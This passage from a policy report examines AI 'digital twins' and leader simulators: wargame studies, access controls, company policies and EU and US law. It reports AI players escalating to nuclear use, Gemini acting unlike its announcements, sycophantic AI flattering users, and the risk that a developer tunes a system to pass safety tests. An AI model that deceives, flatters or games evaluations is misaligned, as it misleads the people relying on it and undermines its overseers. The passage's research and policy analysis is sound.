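Gemini's erratic play made it harder to predict, but it won only 4 of its 12 games against the other two models. Its actions matched what it had announced only about half the time, compared with roughly three quarters for the others, and it described its unpredictability as a strategic tool. A leader who behaves erratically to avoid being predicted by a simulator may likewise frighten opponents without gaining anything.

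Payne thinks such simulations are promising if researchers can establish where models reason like people and where they do not. His tournament had no human players, so it does not show how far the models' behavior differs from what leaders would do in the same games. The models were also not told to imitate particular real leaders.

### Does the model escalate, or does the game make it?

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a wargame that at first produced much less escalation. AI players controlled two nuclear-armed countries with a long-running border dispute and set their own goals. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, and they avoided it again when the researchers gave one side, Red, more tactical nuclear weapons. In the third version, the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear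 weapons.

League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives may matter more than a model's disposition. They contrast this with the view of analysts Panda and Reddie that models escalate because their training data contains far more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about de-escalation. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a list, so the researchers cannot tell which difference explains why their results differ from his.

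If the training data causes escalation, a digital twin will make a cautious leader look too aggressive. If the objective in the prompt causes it, whoever writes the prompt may largely decide the outcome. The George Mason wargame points to the second problem, since its prompt penalised escalation and produced an unusually cautious simulated Russia.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models with students at American universities who had taken part in four simulations, about the Middle East, the rivalry over Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students represented a government or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round, from lists of three to six options. The models received the same briefings and lists.

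In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students from 25% (Grok 4.1) to 54% (Gemini 3) of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% (Mistral 3) and 33% (Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.2). Random guessing among three to six options would match 17% to 33% of the time, so some of the second-round results may be no better than chance. Agreement was highest in the wildfire scenario, where the participants had a common problem, and lowest in the Arctic scenario, where they were rivals.

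The drop in the second round may exaggerate how quickly models and people diverge. The students discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, but under the published prompt, a model produces both rounds in one answer and chooses for every participant. The models therefore could not react to an opponent's actual move, which is the most important thing to get right in a crisis simulation. The students were also not experienced leaders, so matching them is only a partial test of realism.

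All six models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, yet most often justified their choices by citing stability and de-escalation. Solopova and colleagues conclude that the models lean towards cooperative reasoning and rarely explain their actions in adversarial terms. This is hard to judge because their category for de-escalation also includes deterrence, signals to adversaries and the balance of power, so a model that justified a show of force as deterrence would count as stabilising.

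Payne's results differ from these, but both studies could be right. GPT-5.2 appears in both, and its behaviour in Payne's tournament alone ranged from passivity to nuclear strikes. A language model's level of aggression does not seem to be fixed, so researchers could not measure it once and subtract it from every simulation. They would have to measure it again for each kind of crisis and each way of describing the crisis.

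### Do simulations challenge leaders or agree with them?

The political scientist Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?* that AI may amplify leaders' biases, "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". This can easily happen with a digital twin. Officials who believe a rival is bluffing may describe him in the twin's profile as cautious and anxious to avoid losses. The twin then backs down in most runs, and the officials take this as confirmation that the rival is bluffing.

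The effect on their confidence can be large. Suppose a president thinks there is a 70% chance that a rival will back down. His simulator agrees, and he believes that it provides independent evidence and is right 80% of the time. He should then raise his estimate to

(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 90%

If a second simulator gives the same answer and he treats it the same way, his estimate rises to about 97%. That would justify the demand in the earlier example, where a government had 20 times as much to lose as to gain and needed a 95% chance of success. But if both simulators only repeated what his staff had written in the profiles, the chance is still 70%.

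The way AI systems present answers adds to the problem. The Atlantic Council's *AI agents promise a life free from friction* (2026) warns that fluent answers can create a false sense of certainty when they leave out the uncertainty and reasoning behind them. A twin that gives a confident speech in the rival's style could be more persuasive than a table showing that the simulated rival backed down in six of ten runs.

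Some evidence suggests that AI advice does more than reinforce what people already think. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, including strategic ones. The AI was measurably sycophantic, flattering users and offering more considerations in favour of their initial leanings. Its advice still moved them away from those leanings on average, which most of the experts surveyed had not predicted. The information in the advice generally had more influence than the flattery, although making the AI more sycophantic weakened this shift.

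This is evidence against the idea that flattery alone will trap leaders in their own views. It is weaker evidence about digital twins, because an adviser that draws on general knowledge can introduce facts the user had not considered, whereas a twin has to follow the profile its makers wrote. People who move away from their initial opinion also do not necessarily reach a better decision.

Supporters of simulation argue that it can reveal possibilities that planners have missed, and HCSS uses ARENA for this purpose. Officials are more likely to learn something if people who disagree with them write a second profile. If the twin backs down under one profile and fights under the other, the forecast depends on the point in dispute, and officials need better evidence about the leader. If it fights under both, they have a reason to reconsider their plan, though the language model's tendencies could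 also explain the result.

Officials may learn more from a model's reasoning than from its forecast. In one of Payne's games, Gemini's reasoning included the possibility that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats were hiding preparations for a real strategic strike, but its forecast was only another threat. GPT-5.2 then chose a final nuclear warning, which an accident turned into all-out war. An official who had read the reasoning as well as the forecast would have had a chance to prepare for a strike.

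## What access controls have been proposed for these models?

AI researchers saw the danger of sharing good models of human thinking before anyone was building digital twins from interviews. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) reviewed 29 directions for AI research and listed possible harms of each. They called two of these directions "dual use": inferring what people believe, and modelling how people think more generally, including their attention and memory.

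Critch and Krueger warn that anyone with a detailed enough model of a person can work out what that person would need to see or hear to be convinced of something. In one of their examples, an assistant named Bob realises that his busy boss has missed the last line of a long email from a company she wants as a client, and he tells her to reread it. Someone who wanted her to sign a bad contract could use the same insight to put the worst clause at the end.

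Critch and Krueger worried mainly about a future AI system that manipulates people on too large a scale for anyone to stop, and less about one person modelling another. They also had a reason for keeping precise models of people secret that was largely unrelated to manipulation. An independent institution could use these models to test whether a new AI system is safe, but if the system's developer had the same models, it could tune the system to pass the test. Critch and Krueger did not work out rules for who should be allowed to use such models.

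Structured access lets outsiders use a model only through a controlled service, as a compromise between publishing the model and keeping it secret. Toby Shevlane, a researcher in AI governance, set out the idea in 2022. Because the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can record who asked what and tighten the rules later, neither of which is possible once people have downloaded the model.

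### The scheme for the interview-based twins

The most detailed access scheme for a behavioural simulator covers the 1,052 digital twins that Park and colleagues built from two-hour interviews. The researchers had to decide which questions to allow, how much of each answer to show and who could have access. Users who can ask anything can probe for details that identify a participant, but each restriction has a drawback. Users who see only averages cannot simulate how particular people would interact, and requiring approval from a university ethics board adds a step for many machine-learning researchers, whose field does not usually require it.

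In 2024 the researchers planned two levels of access.

| | Open access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Academic researchers who sign a usage agreement | Researchers whose project the team has approved |
| What they submit first | The signed agreement | A statement of the project's purpose and its potential harms to participants |
| What they can ask | The surveys and experiments from the original study | Their own questions |
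| What they see | Combined results for a group they choose | Each twin's answer |

Researchers with open access could also suggest new questions for the team to review. Neither level included the interviews, apart from a sample to show their format. The scheme borrows from genome banks, because DNA is also useful to researchers and hard to anonymise.

The team planned mainly for harms to participants' privacy and reputation. In their worst case, someone manipulates a twin into making a defamatory statement and attributes it to the real person. They did not discuss someone using a twin to bargain against the person it represents. That user would need individual answers to their own questions, which the restricted level provides, so the main safeguard against this use is the review of the user's stated purpose.

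### Consent, withdrawal and audit in practice

The researchers worked with Stanford's ethics board on the project for more than six months. They replaced participants' names with pseudonyms but warned participants that "achieving complete anonymity remains challenging". Participants spoke an average of about 6,500 words on their childhood, work, family and opinions, and someone who knows a participant might recognise them from a few of those words.

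The team also told participants that the models might become more powerful and infer more about them than was possible at the time, so nobody could fully describe in advance what participants were agreeing to. This is a real possibility with persona prompting because the researchers can give an old interview to any new language model, as they did in 2026 when they moved from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5. They had promised to tell participants about significant changes that affect their privacy, and to reassess the risks when necessary.

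Participants can withdraw at any time, and for 25 years after the study the team will try to honour requests to remove data. The youngest participants were 18, so this period will end when they are in their early forties.

How much a participant's withdrawal achieves depends on how the developers built the twin. A twin made by prompting a model with the participant's transcript can't run once every copy of the transcript is gone. The 2026 revision includes models that the team fine-tuned on participants' answers. Deleting someone's answers doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them, so the developers would have to retrain it without those answers. Withdrawal also can't recall results that other researchers have already downloaded.

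Accounts differ on whether the audit log was ever built. In January 2025 Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported that the team had set up a log for every twin that let participants see what their twins were doing. That May, Park, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, described the log only as a possibility they had proposed. The May account is better evidence because the researchers wrote it themselves. Their 2024 plan did commit them to recording how people used the service, but that record would be a much weaker safeguard if only staff, and not participants, could read it.

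A log that shows participants what people have asked their twins also creates a privacy risk. To provide it, the team must keep a record of which twin belongs to which participant, and pseudonyms are supposed to hide that link.

### What Stanford shares in 2026

Under the 2026 revision, which differs somewhat from the original plan, anyone can download the study's code, questionnaires and combined results. Academic researchers can apply for participants' de-identified answers, the simulations' answers to the same questions and each simulation's scores. The listed access does not include asking individual simulations new questions. Park and colleagues have not publicly released the interviews or the simulations built from them, and they rule out any commercial use.

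The scores for how accurately each simulation matches its participant should be protected as carefully as the answers. A hostile user who identified the participants could use the scores to tell which of them were easiest to predict.

These safeguards protect only the 1,052 people who took part. The software that conducts the interviews and builds the twins is public, so anyone with a long interview of another person can make a similar twin. The interview could be a recorded job interview or a politician's published conversations with journalists.

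In their policy brief, Park and colleagues urge other researchers to adopt their safeguards. They suggest that funders make such protections a condition of research grants and that policymakers consider "bright-line rules" on which human simulations to allow. Grant conditions would apply to universities but not to employers or political consultants who pay for their own models.

### Companies that sell simulated people

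Three of the Stanford researchers, Park, Liang and Bernstein, later co-founded a company called Simile, and a fourth, Willer, holds equity in it. Simile says it is building a model that "predicts human behavior in any situation". Dina (2026) reports in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* that the company has raised $200 million at a $2 billion valuation. Its customers survey AI twins of real consumers instead of running conventional market research.

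Simile can't use the Stanford interviews, because Stanford holds them and the participants agreed only to academic research. The strictest published access scheme therefore applies to a fixed group of volunteers, while companies build commercial models with other data and under other rules.

Those rules are mostly contracts between a seller and its customers. Artificial Societies' *Terms of Service* leave the commercial terms to a separate document for each customer. Synthetic Users' *Acceptable Use Policy* requires users to be at least 18 and to agree expressly to its rules before they upload anything. The people whom customers model are normally not parties to these contracts. They may not know that the contracts exist, and would have trouble finding out whether a customer had broken one.

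A company doing market research on a slogan wants to know what share of its customers will like it and has little use for one named person's answer. Sellers of these models could therefore restrict most buyers to group results without losing much business, and those results would be of little use to a negotiator, who needs to predict one person.

### The Large Behavioral Model and ARENA

Yellin and colleagues obtained written consent from participants in the Large Behavioral Model project and replaced their identities with codes. The researchers store names separately, with restricted access, and have a process for removing identifying details from written answers within 30 days. They keep questionnaire data for seven years. Participants can withdraw at any time and ask for their data to be deleted, within limits set by the consent form and the law.

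None of this protects the person whose choices the model predicts. Volunteers agreed to help train the model, but once it is trained, a user can enter a trait profile of anyone, including someone who has never heard of the project and has not consented. Yellin and colleagues list negotiation analysis among the model's applications but do not discuss misuse or who may use the model. They keep their training data proprietary, which makes the model harder to copy.

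The leaders simulated in ARENA contributed no data themselves. HCSS builds the simulations from political psychologists' ratings, so it doesn't need the leaders' cooperation. Its public website has one link for opening the tool and another for registering. An operator can use registration to identify a service's users if the operator checks the names they give, but registration doesn't limit what they ask.

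HCSS's warning that ARENA is not a forecasting tool addresses the separate danger that users will trust the results too much. It would not deter a government that wanted to find out which NATO leader would give way first. For now, the lack of evidence that the simulated leaders behave like the real ones probably protects those leaders more than registration does.

### The possible controls

Developers have adopted some controls for behavioural simulators, and researchers have proposed others. The rest come from fields with similar problems.

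| Control | Status | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Consent of the person modelled | Adopted for some research twins | Medical and social research |
| Vetted users | Adopted for Stanford's individual-level data | Genome banks |
| Group results only | Adopted for Stanford's open data | Official statistics |
| Limits on repeated questions | Borrowed | Statistical databases and online AI services |
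| Logs of use | Planned by the Stanford team; a version open to participants is a proposal | Online AI services |
| Bans on modelling officials or opponents | Borrowed | AI companies' election rules |
| Withheld models | Adopted for Stanford's twins | Closed AI models |

Requiring the target's consent would prevent most hostile uses if users obeyed, since few people would agree to let an opponent model them. But a hostile user can work from public speeches and posts without telling anyone. Consent also means little when the person has no real choice, as when a job applicant must complete a personality test to be considered. The rule would also end legitimate research on political leaders, because no planner studying a crisis could ask a hostile president for permission.

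Vetting keeps out anonymous and casual users but works less well against someone with a respectable employer and a plausible purpose. An official's security staff would ask a model of her the same questions as people planning to manipulate her would. Reviewers could tell the two groups apart by requiring the official's signed consent. Vetting combined with consent would allow most defensive uses, but it wouldn't help a mediator who needs to model both sides and has the agreement of only one.

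Showing only group results hides individual answers, but a user who can choose the groups may be able to work them out. Suppose 40 twins rate their willingness to accept a deal from 0 to 100, and the service reports an average of 52. The user then adds a condition that excludes one woman, and the average for the other 39 is 51. Her rating is

40 × 52 − 39 × 51 = 91

A minimum group size of 30 would not prevent this. Rounding helps much more. If the service had rounded both averages to the nearest whole number, the user would know only that her rating was above 51.

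A similar risk led to access controls on genomic data. In 2008, Homer and colleagues showed that someone who already has a person's DNA profile can tell from a study's combined results whether that person probably took part. The US National Institutes of Health responded by moving such results from open to controlled access.

Limits on repeated questions make it harder to combine answers in this way, or to collect enough of them to train a copy of the twin. They give little protection against a user who wants to learn just one thing. Suppose the van buyer knows that the seller's lowest price is between €8,000 and €10,000. If each question to her twin halves the range, he needs only five questions to find the twin's lowest price to within €100.

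Such limits would also only partly disrupt influence operations that test many messages and select the best. An operator who can test only 20 messages still gets more than half the benefit of testing 1,000. The operator can also open several accounts unless the service verifies users' identities.

Logs can deter users who have a reputation to lose and help investigators after the fact, but they do not prevent a first misuse. A hostile question in a log also often looks ordinary. "Would she accept €8,100?" could come from a mediator, a researcher or the buyer. The woman being modelled might recognise the price of her van, which is an argument for letting people see the logs of their own twins. That access might have to be delayed, because researchers may not want participants to read their questions before a study is finished.

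A ban on modelling officials is simple to state, and AI companies have enforced similar rules. In January 2024, OpenAI suspended the developer of a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, then a candidate for US president. The chatbot's backers supported Phillips, so a strict rule can block friendly uses as well as hostile ones. Users can also get around a name filter by describing an official's career and character without naming her.

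A ban on modelling opponents would be much harder to define, because negotiators normally prepare by thinking about what the other side will accept, and coaches have long played the counterpart in practice sessions. A narrower rule could allow this ordinary preparation but prohibit building a twin from data that the target gave for another purpose, such as medical records or a job application.

Withholding a model stops people from removing its safeguards and running it unobserved, but it can't help with models that are already public, such as Centaur and Be.FM. Theft is also a risk because the valuable part of a model can be very small. Yellin and colleagues trained their model by adding new weights to Llama without changing the original ones. Their settings imply about 42 million new weights, roughly 0.5% of the full model's size. In a common format, these would fit in a file of about 84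 megabytes, which anyone could email in a few parts.

### What the large AI companies forbid

A user can prompt a general model with a persona instead of using a specialised simulator. Given only Big Five scores, Claude 4.5 Sonnet predicted choices about as well as the Large Behavioral Model, so the rules for general models matter at least as much as the rules for simulators. The companies revise these rules often.

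OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 come closest to prohibiting trait profiles. They ban classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, manipulating people, and exploiting their vulnerabilities. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 prohibits targeting voters and running influence operations on behalf of governments. Google's policy of December 2024 bans tracking people without their consent and using personal data without legally required consent.

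Meta's rules for Llama 3.1, the base of the Large Behavioral Model, forbid users from inferring sensitive information about people without the necessary rights and consents. The rules apply to anyone who downloads Llama 3.1, but Meta can't see what people do with it on their own computers.

Companies that run their models as a service can at least look for violations, which is how OpenAI found the Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. A single manipulative negotiator is harder to spot, because an employee who wants to practise asking for a raise might ask a chatbot to play her impulsive, conflict-averse manager, and someone planning to exploit the manager could type the same request.

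The companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out the severe risks they test for before releasing a model. In the 2025 versions, only Google DeepMind tracked manipulation. It added the category in September 2025 to cover models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and so cause severe harm on a large scale. OpenAI had tracked persuasion since 2023 but removed that category in April 2025, saying it would address the problem through its usage rules and investigations. Anthropic's framework focused on weapons and automated AI research, and Meta's on cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

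A framework that tracks manipulation may still miss models that predict individuals' choices. Google DeepMind's manipulation category concerns what a model can persuade people to do, but a simulator might only forecast whether an official will give way, leaving its user to do the persuading. To cover such simulators, developers would have to test how accurately a model predicts identified people and whether that accuracy helps someone exploit those people.

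### Would controls stop a determined user?

The main objection to all of these controls is that determined users can build their own simulators. The Large Behavioral Model uses a small open model, and its developers published their main training settings. Recruiting volunteers is also affordable. Park and colleagues paid each participant $90 plus a small bonus, so 2,500 people would cost $225,000 before bonuses. In the earlier example, a one-point increase in the chance of a favourable decision was worth €500,000 to a foreign company. Intelligence services have far larger budgets and will not seek permission to build a simulator.

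This is a strong argument against relying on access controls to restrain governments, but a weaker one against controls on everyone else. In the earlier example, a reliable forecast raised the van buyer's expected gain by €520. If getting the forecast takes more money and trouble than that gain is worth to him, he will do without it. Most people who might misuse a simulator in a negotiation are in his position, as are many small employers and landlords. Removing the services that are easiest to use could deter them even if the technology remained available.

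Defenders of controls can also reply that data on the target is scarcer than the model. A government can pay thousands of volunteers to answer questionnaires, but it can't make a foreign minister answer them. It has to infer her traits from speeches and intercepted messages, and such inferences are often wrong. The target's data may therefore be the most valuable thing to protect. An agency that stole an official's psychological assessment could use it with any model, including an unrestricted one.

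Data for checking a twin's accuracy is also scarce. Someone who secretly builds a twin of an official can't ask her to take the same tests as the twin, as Stanford's participants did, so he may not learn how often it is wrong until he has acted on its predictions.

The shortage of data may not last. In their 2026 revision, Park and colleagues cite work suggesting that a model can accurately predict people's later behaviour from records of their everyday computer use, collected with consent. It is unclear whether this would extend to bargaining or crises. If it does, an employer that monitors its staff's computers could already hold the data it needs to model them in a pay negotiation, and restricting access to specialised simulators would not take that data away.

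## What does the law allow?

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general ban on predicting what a particular person will decide. Their laws restrict some of the data people can collect for a prediction and some of the ways they can use the prediction, but few rules apply to the model that makes it.

| Stage | Rule | Who must follow it | Who enforces it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
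| All stages | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), EU | Organisations in the EU, and those elsewhere that monitor people there | National data protection authorities | In force since 2018 |
| Collecting data | Rule on bulk sensitive data, US | Americans and US companies dealing with buyers linked to six countries | Justice Department | In force since April 2025 |
| Collecting data | Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, US | Data brokers | Federal Trade Commission | In force since June 2024 |
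| Building the model | AI Act rules for general-purpose models, EU | Developers of those models | European Commission | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Using the prediction | AI Act bans, EU | Developers and professional users | National market surveillance authorities | In force since February 2025 |
| Using the prediction | Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, New York | Businesses that sell to consumers | State attorney general | In force since November 2025 |
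| Using the prediction | Privacy rules on automated decisions, California | Larger businesses and data sellers | State privacy agency and attorney general | Businesses must comply from January 2027 |

### Collecting data on a person

The GDPR applies to any information about an identifiable person, including what she has said in public. An organisation needs a legal basis for using this information, such as her consent or a legitimate interest that her interests do not outweigh. If the organisation gets the data from anyone but her, it must normally tell her within a month what kinds of data it holds, where it got them and why it wants them. Hostile users rely on secrecy, so this duty could protect her even if all the data are public.

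The van buyer would probably not have to inform the seller, because the GDPR exempts purely personal activities, but a dealer who buys vans for a living would.

Stricter conditions apply to data on health, political opinions, religion, ethnic origin and a few other subjects. An organisation usually needs explicit consent to use such data, unless the person has clearly made them public. Agreeableness and impulsivity are not on the list, but the Large Behavioral Model's scores for post-traumatic stress and harmful drinking are health data. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data also count as sensitive if they reveal such facts indirectly. An organisation that infers depression from someone's posts therefore faces the same conditions as one that obtains their medical file. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

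The United States has no general federal privacy law, and its newest federal limits on data concern foreign buyers. The Justice Department's *Data Security* describes these limits as "effectively export controls" on Americans' sensitive data. CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*, a university guide for researchers, lists the countries of concern as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba.

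The final rule, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (Federal Register, 2025), covers health, financial, biometric, genetic and location data, and certain personal identifiers. Most of its limits apply only to bulk data, such as health records on more than 10,000 Americans or precise locations from more than 1,000 devices. The Large Behavioral Model's planned 2,500 volunteers would be too few to meet the minimum for health data. The rule sets no minimum for sensitive data that a seller markets as linked to current or recent government employees.

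The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act closes part of this gap because it applies even to data about one person. It bars data brokers from passing an American's sensitive data, including private messages and records of online activity over time, to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies they control. Neither law stops a foreign buyer from downloading speeches, interviews and public posts.

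### Building the model

Training a model on personal data also falls under the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, stated in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that a model designed to provide information about the people in its training data cannot be anonymous. A digital twin fine-tuned on someone's answers therefore remains subject to the GDPR as long as anyone keeps it.

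A simulator trained on volunteers holds no data on anyone else, so the GDPR protects other people only once a customer enters their profiles. Predicting their choices then counts as profiling, which the GDPR defines as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their behaviour.

The Court of Justice applied this definition in 2023 to SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain that such scores assume a person will behave like others with similar characteristics. The Large Behavioral Model relies on the same assumption. Profiling is legal if the organisation meets the GDPR's other conditions, but the person profiled can object in many cases.

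These rules may change. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) accompanied a proposal to amend the GDPR. The proposal would have confirmed that developers can rely on legitimate interests to train AI. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text, shows that governments were still negotiating the proposal in May 2026.

The EU's AI Act adds few restrictions on most simulators at this stage. It exempts research and development before release, as well as systems that serve only scientific research, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act's strictest duties for models apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones on the market.

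The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out one way to meet those duties. Developers who sign it must assess every such model for four risks, including harmful manipulation. The code defines this as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It also lists forecasting and strategising among the capabilities that can create systemic risk. A developer who took both provisions seriously would test how well a model predicts these decision-makers, as well as how well it persuades them.

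The code is voluntary, although the duties behind it are not. The experts who led the drafting assumed that it would concern only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, the base of the Large Behavioral Model, on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives

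6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³

That is about one fourteenth of the threshold, and fine-tuning on data from 2,500 volunteers would add almost nothing. The specialised simulator is therefore not subject to duties that probably apply to a leading general model, even if the simulator predicts individuals better.

Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026) reports that a regulation adopted in July lets the Commission examine the covered models through their online interfaces and, where necessary, their source code.

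### Using the prediction

The AI Act bans several uses of AI, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The 2026 amendments kept these bans and added two on sexual images. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, the amendments rolled back nothing already in force.

The ban on manipulation applies only when four conditions are met. Someone must sell or use an AI system. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Those techniques must seriously impair, or be intended to seriously impair, a person's ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes a decision she otherwise would not have made. Finally, that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

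The European Commission's guidelines cover physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. They set no monetary threshold for a significant loss. Under the guidelines, authorities should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The user does not have to intend harm. One of the guidelines' examples of a manipulative technique is a system that uses an individual's personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages to them, which closely resembles the test-and-select loop of an influence operation.

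The van buyer's low offer would not meet these conditions. The buyer tells the seller nothing false, she is free to refuse, and she loses at most €900 compared with the higher offer. The answer is less clear if a business uses AI to choose the moment as well as the price. The European Commission regards it as manipulation when a system secretly infers consumers' emotions to offer them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. Even then, the ban applies only if significant harm is likely.

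A simulator may also fall outside the ban because it only forecasts, while the ban covers an AI system that "deploys" manipulative techniques. If a model predicts that an official will disclose a secret when flattered, and a person then flatters her, it is doubtful that the AI system has deployed a technique. The guidelines do not settle this, and they advise interpreting the bans narrowly. They are also not binding, since only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

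A separate ban covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also applies only if the AI materially distorts behaviour and causes significant harm, but the person's ability to make an informed decision need not be impaired. Most weaknesses in a trait profile, such as impulsivity, do not qualify, and the European Commission expressly excludes loneliness. Temporary unemployment and heavy debt can qualify. An employer who used a digital twin to press an applicant into ruinous terms might therefore break this ban by exploiting her unemployment, but would not break it by exploiting only her dislike of conflict.

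The ban on predicting crime applies even if no one is harmed. It prohibits using AI to assess someone's risk of committing an offence solely from profiling or personality traits. Police could not, for example, use AI to flag someone as a likely fraudster solely because of her Big Five personality scores. They may use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban covers private companies mainly when they act for the police. It does not cover predictions of lawful choices, such as whether someone will concede in a negotiation.

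The ban on social scoring also doesn't require significant harm, and it may matter more in ordinary negotiations. It covers AI that classifies people over time by their behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted personality. It applies if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated setting, or to unfavourable treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. The ban could cover a landlord who derived an "agreeableness" score from years of an applicant's holiday posts and charged the applicant more because of it. No court appears to have ruled on such a case.

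The GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that significantly affect someone. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The seller of a simulator could similarly be responsible if its customers simply followed the output. A negotiator who treats a forecast as one consideration among several would probably fall outside this rule.

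Another EU regulation allows online political advertisements to be targeted at people only with their explicit consent and only using data they provided themselves. It bans profiling with sensitive data altogether. These rules constrain parties and advertising companies more than covert operators, who would not disclose that they had bought an advertisement.

In the United States, rules on how these models are used come mostly from the states. New York requires a business to tell consumers when an algorithm has set a price using their personal data. The law does not limit the price or apply to wages or deals between companies. A federal judge dismissed a retail association's challenge to it in October 2025.

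California's rules apply when technology replaces, or largely replaces, human judgement in decisions about loans, housing, education, jobs, pay or healthcare. From January 2027, businesses must give notice before using technology this way, explain the decision on request and, with exceptions, let people opt out. The rules cover an employer who lets a simulator set a salary offer, but not one who reads its forecast and then uses her own judgement to decide. Virginia and several other states also let residents opt out of profiling for important decisions, but Virginia's law does not protect people acting in a job or on behalf of a business.

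### The exemption for armies and intelligence services

The AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exemption depends on the purpose, so it also covers a private contractor working for an intelligence service. A company that sells the same simulator to an army and to law firms must comply with the Act, but the army's use remains exempt.

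This exemption covers much of what earlier sections described, including simulated leaders for war planning and the proposals to find "opportunities for influence" over them. The argument for the exemption is that national security is the responsibility of EU member states. Those states are still bound by their own constitutions and human rights treaties, but a foreign leader they model can rarely rely on either.

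### Three cases

Suppose a company in the EU builds a digital twin of a supplier's chief negotiator from her public interviews. The GDPR applies even though she acts for her employer and spoke in public. The company could argue that preparing for a negotiation is a legitimate interest. That argument is plausible for notes on her past positions but much weaker for an inferred anxiety score. The company would also have to tell her about the twin, and it could hardly claim that informing one person takes disproportionate effort. Once she knows, she can object or change her behaviour. The AI Act's bans probably do not apply, since a tough offer is not manipulation and any loss falls mainly on her employer.

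In most of the United States, the same company could do this without telling her. California is a partial exception because its privacy law also covers people at work. The law's definition of personal information excludes much public material, but the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that it includes inferences drawn from that material. If she suspected that a large business had made inferences about her, she could therefore ask what they were.

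The second case is a foreign intelligence service that models an American legislator. It can legally collect her speeches and votes. American brokers may not sell her location history or private messages to a service from one of the covered countries, and the rule on bulk data also restricts sales to other foreign buyers who might pass the data on. These laws bind the sellers, so fines would do little to deter a service that steals the data or buys it through a front company that deceives the broker.

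The service is more likely to commit a crime when it acts on the model's predictions. Bribery and blackmail are illegal with or without a model. Acting in the United States as an agent of a foreign government without notifying the attorney general is also an offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison. Britain's National Security Act 2023 goes further and makes foreign interference an offence in itself, for example when someone uses deception on behalf of a foreign power to influence how an official does her job. Prosecutors can use these laws against a local helper but not against an analyst who runs the simulator abroad. Governments usually respond to such people with sanctions or by expelling diplomats.

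The third case is a think tank that publishes a simulation of a president, as HCSS has done with several leaders. American law strongly protects this as political speech. A president who sued for defamation would have to prove that the publisher made a false statement of fact, either knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, which is difficult when the publisher labels the output as a simulation. In the EU, ratings of a leader's personality are personal data, but national laws make exceptions for journalism and academic work. The AI Act requires labels on realistic fake audio and video. None of these rules limits what a hostile government does with the published simulation.

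The law therefore constrains the company most and the foreign service least, even though the foreign service could do the most damage and the company's misuse would cost the target's employer some money.

### Does anyone need a new right?

In 2014, the legal scholars Bublitz and Merkel proposed protecting the mind more directly, through a human right to mental self-determination. They argued that criminal law punishes even slight injuries to the body but leaves many serious interferences with the mind unpunished. Their proposal concerns manipulation, so it would apply to someone who used a twin to bypass a person's judgement, but not to someone who only built one.

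Other proposals deal with the prediction itself. In 2019 Wachter and Mittelstadt called for a "right to reasonable inferences". Before using a high-risk inference, organisations would have to show that the data are relevant and the method is reliable, and people could challenge the results. Many current digital twins would be hard to justify this way. In 2021 the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff wrote that a person loses "predictive privacy" when someone uses data about many other people to predict sensitive facts about her without her knowledge.

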